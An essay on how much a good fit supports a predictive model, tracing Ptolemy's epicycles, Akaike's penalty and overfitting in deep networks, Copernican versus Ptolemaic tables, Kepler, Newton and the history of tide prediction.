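A model with 780 terms can fit any 780 positions, so we learn nothing about Mars when it fits 780 positions of Mars. Observations support a model only if they could have contradicted it.

Most models are less flexible than this, so it would help to know how much to discount a good fit. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober (1994) proposed an answer in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. An extra adjustable constant never worsens a model's fit, but part of any improvement comes from following noise. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike had worked out how much this flatters a model on average. His correction gives the following score, in which a higher number means better expected predictions:

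score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable constants

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve and their typical size is known, it equals −S/2 plus a fixed number, where S is the sum of the squared errors after each is divided by the typical error. Adding a circle with a given speed adds two constants, its radius and its starting angle, so the circle improves the score only if it lowers S by more than 4. A circle that fits only noise lowers S by about 2 on average. Forster and Sober concluded that simplicity can guide us to accurate predictions even if we don't assume that nature is simple.

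Akaike's rule would have allowed some extra epicycles. Even with the best constants, Ptolemy's arrangement for Mars leaves a scatter of 0.31°, while a good ancient observation was accurate to about 0.17°. The arrangement's own error therefore adds about 3.5 to S for each observation. If another circle had removed just half of that, a dozen observations would have been more than enough to justify it. By this standard, astronomers added too few circles, even though extensions with one or two extra epicycles were well within the mathematical abilities of the sixteenth century, according to *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*.

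### Networks that can fit random labels

This account explains large neural networks less well. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, took 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and gave each one a random label. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels perfectly, but did no better than chance on new photographs because there was no pattern to learn. When they trained the same network on the true labels, without the usual methods for preventing overfitting, it again fitted every example but also classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly.

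Akaike's score would rank this network far below blind guessing. Blind guessing among ten classes gives each true label a probability of one tenth, so the log-likelihood for 50,000 photographs is about −115,000. A perfect fit can raise that to zero at most, and the formula then subtracts 1.6 million for the network's weights. This doesn't refute Akaike, whose theorem assumes many more observations than constants, but it does show that counting constants is a poor way to judge how well a large network will predict.

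Making a network larger can even reduce its error on new data. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* that this error often rises as a model grows, peaks when the model is just large enough to fit all its training examples, and then falls again as it grows further. Statisticians call this double descent.

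The likely explanation is that a large network could fit its examples in an enormous number of ways, and training tends to pick certain kinds of fit over others. Researchers call this preference the network's inductive bias. A method for fitting circles can have one too. An astronomer with 50 observations and 1,000 circles has infinitely many exact fits to choose from. If he always picks the one that uses the fast circles least, he will get a fairly smooth curve. If the planet really moves smoothly, that curve will probably be about right between his observations, even though he has 20 times as many circles as observations.

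Wilson (2025) makes this argument about networks in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He shows that a polynomial with far more terms than it needs can, like a network, fit pure noise yet predict well when the data have a simple pattern, provided the fitting procedure penalises higher powers more heavily. On his account, a trained model's complexity depends on the length of the shortest description that specifies it, so even a network with millions of weights may be simple. That seems to me the right way to remove the paradox, but researchers still disagree about how much of the bias towards simple patterns comes from a network's layout, its size or the training algorithm.

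The comparison with epicycles is partly right, because deep networks do have the flexibility that people wrongly attribute to Ptolemy's system. But flexibility can explain only why a network fits its training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on true labels and an equally flexible one on random labels, and the one trained on random labels was useless on new photographs.

### How much could Ptolemy adjust?

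Ptolemy had very little freedom to adjust his model to fit the observations. His model of Mars has four constants and three starting directions, but the rule that ties the epicycle to the mean Sun fixes two of these seven numbers, which leaves five. Once a handful of observations had fixed those five, any new observation of the planet's position could contradict the model.

Ptolemy's model would have failed if Mars had behaved differently. In the model, the outer planets can move backwards only around the time they stand opposite the Sun. If Mars had turned back while it was near the Sun in the sky, changing the five numbers could not have saved the model. Ptolemy also could not have made Mars follow a square. His arrangements leave errors even with the best-fitting constants, which a system that could fit anything would not.

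Ptolemy's model of Mars had five adjustable numbers, and on most dates it predicted the planet's position among the stars to within about a degree. It was this accurate because its two circles corresponded to the real orbits of Mars and the Earth, not because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

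## What brought Ptolemy's astronomy down, and was its replacement more accurate?

Some failures of Ptolemy's astronomy did far more damage than others. Astronomers could correct many of the errors in their tables by resetting a few constants, but to correct the rest they had to change the arrangement of the planets in their model.

### The Moon, Venus and the distance of Mars

Ptolemy tuned his models to predict directions, and their worst faults were in other quantities, such as distance. As described earlier, his model implies that the Moon's apparent width nearly doubles, which anyone can see is false. Gingerich (2020), in *Gallucci's pseudo Copernican equatorium, Venice, 1593*, calls this one of the two major stumbles in the system. It did not bring the system down, though, and Ibn al-Shatir later built a model in which the Moon's distance varied much less and the Earth still did not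 move.

Venus was a more serious problem. Ptolemy kept the centre of its epicycle on the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, and he put Venus's whole shell between the Earth and the Sun. The epicycle then lies entirely inside a circle whose diameter runs from the Earth to the Sun. From any point inside that circle, the directions to the Earth and the Sun are more than a right angle apart. The Sun would therefore always light mostly the side of Venus facing away from us, so we should never see it more than half lit.

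In the autumn of 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus was a small, almost fully lit disc. Over the next few months the lit part narrowed to a half and then to a crescent, while the disc grew larger. Venus must therefore pass beyond the Sun as well as in front of it. Ptolemy's model kept Venus on the near side of the Sun, where no choice of constants could reproduce these phases. If its shell were moved to the far side, Venus would never show a crescent.

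Ptolemy's model could still be repaired easily, by enlarging both of Venus's circles in the same proportion until the deferent was as big as the Sun's own circle. Venus then travels round the Sun, which sits at the centre of the epicycle, and the model gives the correct phases without changing any predicted longitude. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had already published a system of this kind in 1588, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth. Galileo's observation refuted Ptolemy's placing of Venus, but it was consistent with both Tycho's system and that of Copernicus.

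Tycho had tried to refute Ptolemy by measuring the distance of Mars. In Ptolemy's system of nested spheres, Mars is always farther away than the Sun, but in Copernicus's system and Tycho's own, at its closest it is about half as far away as the Sun. Tycho planned to observe Mars soon after sunset and again before sunrise. Between the two observations, the daily rotation would change his viewpoint by a large part of the Earth's diameter, and the nearer Mars was, the more it would shift against the stars.

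In 1585 Tycho obtained a negative shift, which is impossible at any distance. He attributed it to the atmosphere, which bends light from objects near the horizon, and drew up tables to correct for this. In 1587 the corrected shift agreed with Copernicus, and he announced the result in letters to several correspondents. He later found that an error in his correction table had produced the agreement, so it was not evidence for Copernicus. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, explains that Tycho could never have succeeded. Astronomers then thought the Sun was 20 times closer than it is, so they expected a much larger shift than the real one, which is too small to detect with the naked eye.

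### Constants that went out of date

The other major error on Gingerich's list concerns precession, the slow movement of the equinox against the stars. Ptolemy put it at 1° a century, but it is closer to 1° in 71 years. Between his time and 1500, the equinox moved about 19°, while his rate gave about 13.5°. Astronomers noticed the gap and added a variable extra motion called trepidation, but by the time of Copernicus the two motions together were also becoming inaccurate.

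The planets were also no longer where the tables predicted. Gingerich's *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* discusses an undated note at the back of Copernicus's copy of the Alfonsine Tables, in which Copernicus recorded that Mars was more than 2° ahead of its predicted position and Saturn 1.5° behind. Modern calculations show that this combination of errors fits February and March 1504 and virtually no other time. The tables were also wrong by a week or two about when the planets passed one another that winter.

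Copernicus never mentioned these errors as a reason for a new astronomy. Gingerich's explanation is that Copernicus knew he could remove them by changing the constants of the old one. That seems right, because errors from inaccurate constants inconvenience people who use the tables but are almost no evidence about whether the planets move on epicycles.

### What Tycho's notebooks show

Between 1564 and 1601 Tycho repeatedly compared the sky with the predictions of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories. He mostly used the Alfonsine Tables for Ptolemy and the Prutenic Tables for Copernicus. Erasmus Reinhold had calculated the Prutenic Tables from Copernicus's book and published them in 1551. Tycho's observations had a typical error of 2 arcminutes or less, compared with about 10 for a good ancient observation.

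An essay in the journal Inference collects all 301 of Tycho's longitude comparisons. The table below covers the five planets. Its last two columns give the median size of the error in arcminutes, calculated from the individual errors in the essay.

| Planet | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ptolemy, median error | Copernicus, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 61′ | 29′ |
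| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 38′ | 39′ |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 180′ | 53′ |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 61′ | 18′ |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 76′ | 11′ |

The medians printed in the essay measure how much closer the better prediction was than the other, not the error of either table. For Saturn, the Copernican prediction was closer by a median of 2°1′ on the nights when it was better, and the Ptolemaic one by only 3′ on the nights when it was better.

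The Copernican tables were clearly better for Mercury and the three outer planets, and no better for Venus. They were worse for the Sun, where the Ptolemaic prediction was closer in 54 of 73 comparisons, and for the latitudes of the outer planets (their small movements north and south), where it was closer in 84 of 132.

Tycho's 301 comparisons are clustered in time, so they are not independent tests. More than half of those for Mars date from 1591 and 1593. But counting by year instead of by night gives the same result, because the Copernican tables did better on Mars in 13 of the 15 years in which he made a comparison. A few entries look like writing errors, but correcting them would hardly change the medians.

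The worst failure came in August 1593. On the 10th, Tycho measured the longitude of Mars as 346°7½′. The Alfonsine Tables put it at 351°26′, about 5°18′ too far east. The Prutenic Tables put it at 342°0′, about 4°8′ too far west. The errors stayed at 4° or 5° for several weeks.

Whether Copernicus made astronomical predictions more accurate has long been disputed. Gingerich found that the largest errors for Mars in the printed ephemerides were about 5° before Copernicus and still nearly 5° after him. Tycho's notebooks support this finding about the largest errors. But from 29 April to 12 June 1591, the Copernican Prutenic Tables were never more than 22 arcminutes out for Mars, while the Ptolemaic Alfonsine Tables were out by up to 4°21′. Two tables can have the same maximum error even if one comes near it much less often. Gingerich accepts that Tycho's comparisons usually favoured Copernicus.

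Gingerich has also written that the average errors hardly changed, which is harder to reconcile with the notebooks. Part of the difference may be that he looked at ephemerides by different makers over long periods, some full of arithmetical errors, whereas Tycho checked both theories against the sky on the same nights, which he chose himself.

The moving Earth contributed little to Copernicus's advantage. As shown earlier, neither exchanging the Earth and the Sun nor replacing the equant with a small circle changes the predicted directions much. The two sets of tables differed mainly in their constants. Gingerich compares Copernicus's changes to resetting the hands of a clock with a faulty mechanism. In August 1593, the gap of more than 9° between the tables' predictions for Mars came from a difference of only about 2.5° in its position along its orbit, because Mars was near its closest to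 the Earth, where errors along its orbit look almost four times as large.

Giovanni Paolo Gallucci's *Speculum uranicum*, printed in Venice that same year, shows how easily an author could use Copernicus's numbers without his theory. The book had rotating paper discs for working out the positions of the planets. Gallucci taught his readers the Earth-centred vocabulary of deferents and epicycles, but took his numbers from the Prutenic Tables. When Gingerich followed the instructions for the day of Tycho's observation, he got a longitude of 342° for Mars, which matched the Copernican prediction and had the same error.

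The essay in Inference argues that sixteenth-century astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory. They certainly had one to adopt the Prutenic Tables, but anyone could use the tables and still believe that the Earth stood still, as Gallucci did. Tycho had made the comparisons himself but never accepted that the Earth moved.

### What Copernicus gained

The main advantage of Copernicus's system was that it fixed the relative sizes of the orbits. Ptolemy could scale each planet's pair of circles separately, but for Copernicus one circle in every pair was the Earth's orbit, so it had to be the same size for all the planets. With that size fixed, Ptolemy's own ratios put Jupiter at 5.2 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and Saturn at 9.2 times. The modern values are 5.2 and 9.5.

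Copernicus complained that earlier astronomers had worked like someone who combines well-drawn hands, feet and heads from different bodies and ends up with a monster. He pointed out that in his own system the Earth's motion explained several separate facts. Jupiter's backward loops are wider than Saturn's and narrower than those of Mars because the Earth's orbit looks smaller from farther away. Saturn turns back more often than Jupiter because it moves more slowly, so the Earth catches up with it sooner. Ptolemy could reproduce these facts only by setting the right constants for each planet separately.

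None of this made predicted longitudes more accurate, but it did make the theory easier to refute, since a single measured distance could now contradict the whole arrangement. It also gave astronomers a new pattern to explain, that planets farther from the Sun move more slowly. Johannes Kepler took this as a sign that the Sun drives the planets.

### Kepler's false hypothesis for Mars

Kepler joined Tycho in Prague in 1600 and was assigned the problem of Mars's orbit. He published his solution in 1609 in *Astronomia nova*, which he wrote as if it followed the course of his research, including false starts. Studies of his manuscripts show that the research took a different path, according to Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014). The account below follows the book's order.

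Kepler started with twelve oppositions of Mars, ten of them observed by Tycho, because the effect of the Earth's own motion disappears at opposition. He put Mars on a circle and kept Ptolemy's equant, but he calculated the position of the circle's centre from four of the oppositions instead of assuming that it lay halfway between the Sun and the equant. The calculation had no direct solution, and he said he had gone through it at least seventy times.

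Kepler's model of Mars's orbit placed the Sun 0.11332 of a radius from the centre and the equant 0.07232 of a radius from it on the other side. The model agreed with all twelve oppositions to within about 2 arcminutes. Kepler had used only four of them to fit it, so judged by its accuracy on the other eight, it was an excellent model.

Kepler then tested the model's distances. The orbit of Mars is slightly tilted, and the planet's height above the ecliptic looks greater from the Earth than from the Sun by an amount that depends on how far away it is. He calculated from the heights at opposition that the Sun must be between 0.080 and 0.099 of the orbit's radius from its centre. Observations away from opposition gave about 0.093, half the distance from the Sun to the equant, but the model required 0.113. "This hypothesis, so closely in agreement with the observations, is nevertheless false,"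 he wrote. He called it the vicarious, or substitute, hypothesis and went on using it whenever he needed the direction of Mars from the Sun.

Some algebra that Kepler did not have shows why it worked. Let a be the Sun's distance from the centre and b the equant's, as fractions of the radius, and let M again be the mean anomaly. Leaving out the smallest terms, the planet's lead over steady motion is

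(a + b) sin M + ½a(a + b) sin 2M

For the true ellipse, with eccentricity e, the lead is 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M. The circle's first term matches this if a + b = 2e, and its second term also matches if a = (5/4)e, which puts the centre of the circle 62.5 per cent of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler's fitted value was 61 per cent. He had adjusted the position of the centre until it made up for using the wrong curve, but this made the distance from the Sun wrong by about 2 per cent of the radius at either end of the orbit.

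Kepler next moved the centre back to the halfway point. This gave better distances, but the longitudes were now wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, with the largest errors about 45° from either end of the orbit's long axis. This is the gap between the equant and the ellipse described earlier. It was too small for Ptolemy to have seen, but Tycho's observations were accurate enough that Kepler could not ignore it. He wrote that these 8 arcminutes had pointed the way to a reform of the whole of astronomy.

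Kepler had to know where the Earth was before he could find the shape of Mars's orbit. Mars returns to the same point of its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is about 43 days short of completing two circuits. Observations 687 days apart therefore show Mars at one place from different positions of the Earth, and Kepler used that place as a fixed point for working out those positions. Earlier astronomers had the Earth, or the Sun in Earth-centred models, moving at a steady speed on an off-centre circle. Kepler found that the circle was only half as far off centre as they thought, and that the Earth's speed varied. The old orbit had lasted because it gave the Sun's direction correctly to about an arcminute, even though, like the vicarious hypothesis, it gave the wrong distances.

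In *The great Martian catastrophe*, Gingerich attributes the whole error of August 1593 to this misplaced orbit, and says that correcting it cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5° to about half a degree. I doubt it was the whole cause. Both sets of tables misplaced the Earth in much the same way, which should have shifted both predictions in the same direction, but they erred in opposite directions. Kepler also had better constants for Mars, from better observations, and these must account for some of the improvement.

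Once Kepler had worked out the Earth's orbit, he could plot points on the orbit of Mars, and they fell inside the circle at the sides. He tried an egg-shaped curve and again found errors of 8 arcminutes, but in the opposite direction. The true path had to lie midway between the egg and the circle, and after more mistakes he recognised that an ellipse with the Sun at one focus would fit.

Other ovals would have fitted the observations just as well, according to Gingerich, and Kepler's friend David Fabricius told him that a set of circles would too. Kepler insisted on the ellipse because he thought he could give a physical cause for it. He believed, wrongly, that the rotating Sun swept the planets round with something like magnetism, and he did not know that a moving body keeps moving by itself. Newton later said that Kepler had only guessed that the orbit was an ellipse.

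The *Rudolphine Tables*, which Kepler published in 1627, finally made planetary prediction far more accurate. Gingerich gives the largest remaining error for Mars as about 2 arcminutes, compared with nearly 5° for the older tables when the conditions of 1593 returned in 1625. This was more than a hundredfold improvement for the hardest outer planet to predict. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) puts the overall gain at nearly a hundredfold. Kepler also predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. He died in 1630, but Pierre Gassendi observed the transit from Paris.

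### What Newton added, and where his theory failed

Kepler's laws describe how planets move round the Sun. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) derived such orbits from a force between all bodies that is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. This allowed astronomers to calculate things that neither Ptolemy nor Kepler could.

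Newton's theory of gravity lets astronomers calculate a planet's mass from the orbit of one of its moons. If a small body circles a large one at distance r in time T, the mass of the large one is proportional to r³/T². Jupiter's moon Callisto orbits at 0.0126 of the Earth's distance from the Sun and takes 16.7 days, while the Earth takes 365.25 days to orbit the Sun. Jupiter's mass is therefore 0.0126³ × (365.25/16.7)² times the Sun's, or about a thousandth of it. Nobody had fitted the theory to Jupiter's mass, and each of Jupiter's other large moons gives the same answer.

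The same law also applied to comets. Edmond Halley concluded that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one body on a very long ellipse, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in the middle of April 1759. After an absence of 76 years, it did so on 13 March, about a month early.

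By the 1840s Uranus was about 2 arcminutes from its predicted place. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune within 1° of the spot. However, Le Verrier had overestimated both the planet's average distance from the Sun, at 36 times the Earth's instead of 30, and its mass, by a factor of about two. The two errors largely cancelled over the years that mattered, so the direction he predicted was still accurate.

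Le Verrier tried the same method on Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the orbit, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 he reported that it moved faster than their pull could account for. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). He proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun, and astronomers searched for it for decades without success.

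The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried adjusting a constant instead. In 1894 he showed that the excess would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than exactly 2. But this change would affect every orbit, including the Moon's. It would shift the nearest point of the Moon's orbit by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, and better calculations of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out.

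Albert Einstein accounted for the excess in November 1915 with general relativity. In his theory the perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

where G is the gravitational constant, M here is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's average distance (half the length of its orbit) and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury makes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds, and the formula contains nothing that Einstein could have adjusted to fit. In general relativity no force pulls Mercury towards the Sun. The planet follows the straightest path available to it in a spacetime that the Sun's mass has curved. Newton's force had nevertheless been good enough to find Neptune.

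## How were tides predicted before their cause was known?

Sailors had been predicting the tides for centuries before Newton's law of gravity explained them. On most Atlantic coasts the sea rises and falls about twice a day, and the master of a deep ship needs to know when there will be enough water to enter port. The size of the rise also varies. Woodworth (2019), in *Introduction to the Ocean Tide and the Port of Liverpool*, puts the average rise in the Mersey at 8.2 metres for spring tides, the large ones around new and full Moon, and 4.2 metres for neap tides, the small ones around the half Moons.

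### A fixed interval after the Moon

The old rule for predicting tides was that high water at a port follows the Moon's crossing of the meridian by a fixed interval, which sailors came to call the establishment of the port. The Moon crosses the meridian when it is highest in the sky, due south as seen from Europe. The English monk Bede knew in 725 that every place had its own interval. He also noticed that the sea rises and falls 684 times in 354 days, not the 708 times expected from exactly two tides a day. Woodworth (2023), in *Tidal science before and after Newton*, cites this as evidence that Bede linked the tide primarily to the Moon and not the Sun.

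The Moon takes 29.53 days to go from one new Moon to the next. In that time its crossing moves later through the whole 24 hours, which is an average of 24 × 60 / 29.53 = 48.8 minutes a day. Anyone who rounds the month to 30 days gets exactly 48 minutes. (The time from one crossing to the next is 24 hours 50.5 minutes, because the Moon makes only 28.53 crossings in 29.53 days.)

A medieval table headed "flod at london brigge" uses the rounded figure. John William Lubbock (1837), in *On the Tides*, printed part of it from a manuscript that had belonged to St Albans Abbey. The table gives 3:48 for a Moon one day old, 4:36 for two days and so on up to 3:00 for 30 days. All of the printed entries follow one formula:

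time of high water = 3 hours + 48 minutes × age of the Moon in days

For a Moon 10 days old, this gives 3 hours plus 8 hours, or 11 o'clock. For 28 days it gives 25 hours 24 minutes, which is 1:24 after subtracting a full day, as in the table. The other high water of the day comes about 12 hours 25 minutes earlier or later. Rounding the month causes an error of at most about 22 minutes, because the count starts again at each new Moon.

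Lubbock dated the table to the thirteenth century. Hughes (2005), in *A Study in the Development of Primitive and Modern Tide Tables*, argues that it is later, based on its English heading and the shapes of its numerals. The compiler needed only one fact about London, the three hours, to produce every line by addition.

By the sixteenth century, sailors could carry the intervals for many ports in one small book. The 1546 almanac by Guillaume Brouscon, a Breton, had diagrams with 30 divisions, one for each day of the Moon's age. A sheet from about 1550, catalogued as *A portion of a tide table in a seaman's almanac*, was printed from blocks by Brouscon or a follower. One side has charts of the establishments around England, Scotland and Ireland, and the other covers the French Channel coast. A user could find a port's interval and then count forward from it according to the Moon's age.

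Sailors often gave the interval as a compass direction. A new Moon appears close to the Sun, so it is roughly south at noon and west at six in the evening. At the Lizard in Cornwall, high water came when the Moon was in the west, so on the day of a new Moon sailors expected it at six.

The port rule gave the right average but could be badly wrong on a particular day. According to Hughes, the daily delay is typically 34 minutes at the height of the spring tides and as much as 95 minutes after the neaps. London almanacs still used 48 minutes a day plus three hours, and in 1683 the Astronomer Royal, John Flamsteed, complained in *A Correct Tide-Table* that they were often two hours out. Seamen blamed the wind, but Flamsteed thought it unlikely that something so changeable would cause such regular errors.

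Henry Philips had already found a rule for the irregularity in 1668. In modern terms, he added a cosine that moved the time of high water up to 45 minutes earlier or later over about 15 days. In 1682 Flamsteed and his helpers timed more than 80 high waters on the Thames, and he changed the size of Philips's correction and the days on which it peaked. His revised rule, made four years before Newton published an explanation of the tides, matched more than 60 of the observations to within a quarter of an hour. He had used these observations to make the rule, so they were not an independent test, but he also reported that he had never found an error much above half an hour.

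### Theories that nobody used for tables

Galileo thought the tides were evidence that the Earth moves. The Earth rotates daily while it travels round the Sun. The two motions add up on the night side and oppose each other on the day side, so every place speeds up and slows down once a day. Galileo thought this made the seas slosh in their basins, as water does in a barge that changes speed. He confused motion relative to the Sun with motion relative to the Earth. His theory also implies one high tide every 24 hours, although most coasts have two in a little under 25. Kepler pointed this out and attributed the tides to an attraction by the Moon, which Galileo dismissed as mysticism.

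René Descartes proposed in 1644 that a whirling ether fills space and carries the Moon round the Earth. In his theory, the ether presses down on the sea where it is squeezed between the two bodies. This gave two tides for each lunar day, but it put low water under the Moon, where Newton's theory would later put high water. The observed times of high water didn't refute Descartes, because the interval between the Moon's crossing of the meridian and high water varies widely from port to port. Jacques Cassini interpreted measurements made at Brest between 1711 and 1716 as support for Descartes.

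Woodworth's history mentions no tide table calculated from Galileo's or Descartes's theory, and probably nobody made one. A table based on Galileo's theory would have put high water at the same hour every day. Real high water would have been about six hours later after a week, so the table would by then have predicted high water at the time of low water. Descartes's theory did not give the interval for any port, so a compiler would have had to get it from experience, and he could then have used the port rule without the theory.

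Early tide tables differ from Ptolemy's astronomy because a harbour master who stopped believing in vortices would still have made the same predictions. The tables' success therefore does not support the idea that a false explanation can produce good predictions.

### The right cause and the wrong tides

Newton explained in the *Principia* why there are two tides a day. The Moon pulls the water nearest to it more strongly than it pulls the Earth's centre, and it pulls the centre more strongly than the water on the far side. The sea therefore bulges towards the Moon on one side and away from it on the other, and the rotating Earth carries each place through both bulges.

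The Moon's pull on a kilogram is Gm/d², where m is its mass and d its distance. The difference between the pull at the Earth's surface and at its centre, a distance r apart, is approximately

2Gmr/d³

The Sun has about 27 million times the Moon's mass but is about 389 times as far away. Its effect on the tides is therefore 27,000,000/389³, or about 0.46 of the Moon's. At new and full Moon, the two pairs of bulges line up and produce spring tides. At half Moon, they are at right angles and partly cancel, which produces neap tides.

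The same idea explains the irregular delays that Flamsteed could measure but not explain. The Sun's high water comes at the same time every day, while the Moon's comes 50.5 minutes later each day. When the two tides coincide, the combined high water moves by a weighted average of the two delays, 50.5/(1 + 0.46), or about 35 minutes. When they oppose each other, it moves by 50.5/(1 − 0.46), or about 94 minutes. These are almost exactly the typical delays Hughes gives.

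Newton's followers turned this into what became known as the equilibrium theory, which assumes that the water settles at once into the shape that the forces would give it. Daniel Bernoulli, in a prize essay of 1740, wrote the height of the water at any place as

H(cos²θ − ⅓) + h(cos²φ − ⅓)

where θ and φ are the angles at the Earth's centre between that place and the points directly beneath the Moon and the Sun. On an Earth covered by deep water, H would be about 0.54 metres and h about 0.25 metres. The largest ordinary spring tide would therefore rise about 0.8 metres, a tenth of the average spring tide at Liverpool.

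Equilibrium theory also gets the times wrong. It puts high water at the moment the Moon crosses the meridian, but at London it comes about three hours later. Lubbock found that the full delay is longer, because the size and timing of a London tide depend on where the Moon was about 50 hours earlier.

A tidal bulge cannot travel fast enough to stay beneath the Moon at the equator. It would have to cover about 40,000 kilometres in 24.8 hours, or 1,600 kilometres an hour. A long wave in water of depth D travels at √(gD), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In an ocean 4 kilometres deep, that is only about 710 kilometres an hour. Continents also block the wave, and bays and shelves can amplify it. Newton had identified the right force, but nobody could calculate the tide at Liverpool from the force alone.

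Bernoulli dealt with this by keeping the pattern and adjusting it to the port. The formula gave the changes from day to day, while local observations supplied the average range, the delay between new or full Moon and the largest tides, and the relative strength of the Sun's tide. Richard and George Holden used this method for the Liverpool tables they first published in 1770. The city's dockmaster, William Hutchinson, gave them 3,000 observations for the purpose, according to a note of his quoted in *Discussion of Tide Observations Made at Liverpool*.

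The Holdens kept their method secret. The historian Whewell described their tables as probably the best example of a method found by analysing observations. Woodworth later showed that the method was Bernoulli's, and his calculations with it closely match the heights the Holdens published for 1795. Hydro International's *William Hutchinson (1715-1801), Liverpool Dock Master* calls the Holdens' tables the first reliable tide tables available to the British public and says they stayed in print for over 200 years.

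### Laplace, Lubbock and Whewell

Parker, in *Tide Prediction in Colonial America*, credits a 1776 paper by Pierre-Simon Laplace with the first description of how oceans respond dynamically to the forces Newton had identified. Laplace treated the tide as water in motion on a rotating Earth, so its height depends on the depth and shape of the basin as well as on the Moon and Sun. He wrote equations for this motion but could not solve them for real oceans, whose depths nobody had measured.

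If a force rises and falls with a steady rhythm, and the sea responds in proportion to it, the sea settles into the same rhythm. The basin determines how far the water rises and how long it lags behind the force. Astronomers can therefore work out the rhythm even when nobody can calculate the height or the lag.

Whewell and the banker Lubbock returned to collecting observations. In *On the Tides in the Port of London* (1831), Lubbock presented tables compiled by Joseph Dessiou of the Admiralty, who had sorted the high waters recorded at the London Docks by month and by the Moon's age, distance and angle from the equator. The averages gave the corrections to the predicted time and height for each condition. In 1833 the Admiralty began to publish daily predictions for London and three naval dockyards. *The Admiralty Tidal Predictions of 1833* (Hughes and Wall, 2004) compares these predictions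 with observations from the time and a modern calculation.

The private tables then on sale varied in quality. Lubbock's *Note on the Tides in the Port of London* compares three of them with high waters observed in early 1832. On 31 January, their predictions were off by 2, 8 and 26 minutes for the morning tide and by 13, 13 and 31 minutes for the afternoon tide. One day is a tiny sample, but the largest error is still far smaller than the two hours Flamsteed had complained of.

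Lubbock also combined theory with fitting. *The Bakerian Lecture* explains that Bernoulli's table would probably be correct for a globe covered by ocean. At real ports, its corrections for the Moon's distance and the season were far off when counted from the Moon's latest crossing. The theory had the right form, but the delay between a crossing and its effect on the tide had to be found from observations. By 1837 Lubbock had 13,391 observations from Liverpool and 24,592 from London, which he compared with crossings about two days earlier. The times now agreed remarkably well with Bernoulli's theory, though the heights still needed a further shift of half an hour.

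The method worked in fewer places than its users realised. European sailors assumed two nearly equal tides a day, as they had at home. In the Gulf of Tonkin there is often only one, as Francis Davenport of the East India Company reported in 1678. On the Queensland coast, two successive high tides can differ greatly in height. This difference puzzled James Cook and contributed to the near loss of his ship, the *Endeavour*, in June 1770.

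### Adding up cosines

In the 1860s, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and others developed a method that could handle all these coasts. It gives the height of the water at time t as

height = Z + H₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + H₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

Z is the average level. Each cosine is one regular component of the tide. Its speed, ω, comes from the motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun and is the same everywhere. Its height, H, and timing, g, are the harmonic constants, which analysts fit to measurements at each port. (Working tables also allow for slow changes in the Moon's orbit over 18.6 years.)

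The largest component on most coasts is M₂, which repeats every half lunar day, or 12.42 hours. The Sun's equivalent, S₂, repeats every 12 hours. K₁ repeats every 23.93 hours. It arises because the Moon and Sun are usually north or south of the equator, and it makes one of the day's high tides bigger than the other. The heights below, in centimetres, are half of each component's range. Those for M₂ and S₂ at Liverpool follow from the average spring and neap ranges, and Woodworth gives the rest.

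| Component | Period, hours | Liverpool | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₂ | 12.42 | 310 | 23 |
| S₂ | 12.00 | 100 | 13 |
| K₁ | 23.93 | 11 | 16 |

At Liverpool, M₂ and S₂ together give a range of 2 × (3.1 + 1.0) = 8.2 metres when they are in step and 2 × (3.1 − 1.0) = 4.2 metres when they are opposed. The time between one spring tide and the next is the time the faster component takes to gain a whole cycle on the slower one. Taking the lunar period more exactly as 12.4206 hours, this is

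1 / (1/12 − 1/12.4206) = 354.4 hours = 14.77 days

or half the time from one new Moon to the next.

The table also shows why the constants have to come from measurements. Newton's forces alone would make S₂ 0.46 times as large as M₂ everywhere, but the ratio is 0.32 at Liverpool and 0.57 at Venice. K₁ hardly matters at Liverpool but is larger than S₂ at Venice.

The formula is mathematically similar to the sums of circles described earlier, since the height of a point moving steadily round a circle is a cosine. But the periods in the series fitted to Mars came from the length of the record, while the tidal periods come from motions that continue after the record ends. The tidal periods also have to be accurate, because an error of 0.1% in the period of M₂ would make its predicted high water almost nine hours wrong after a year.

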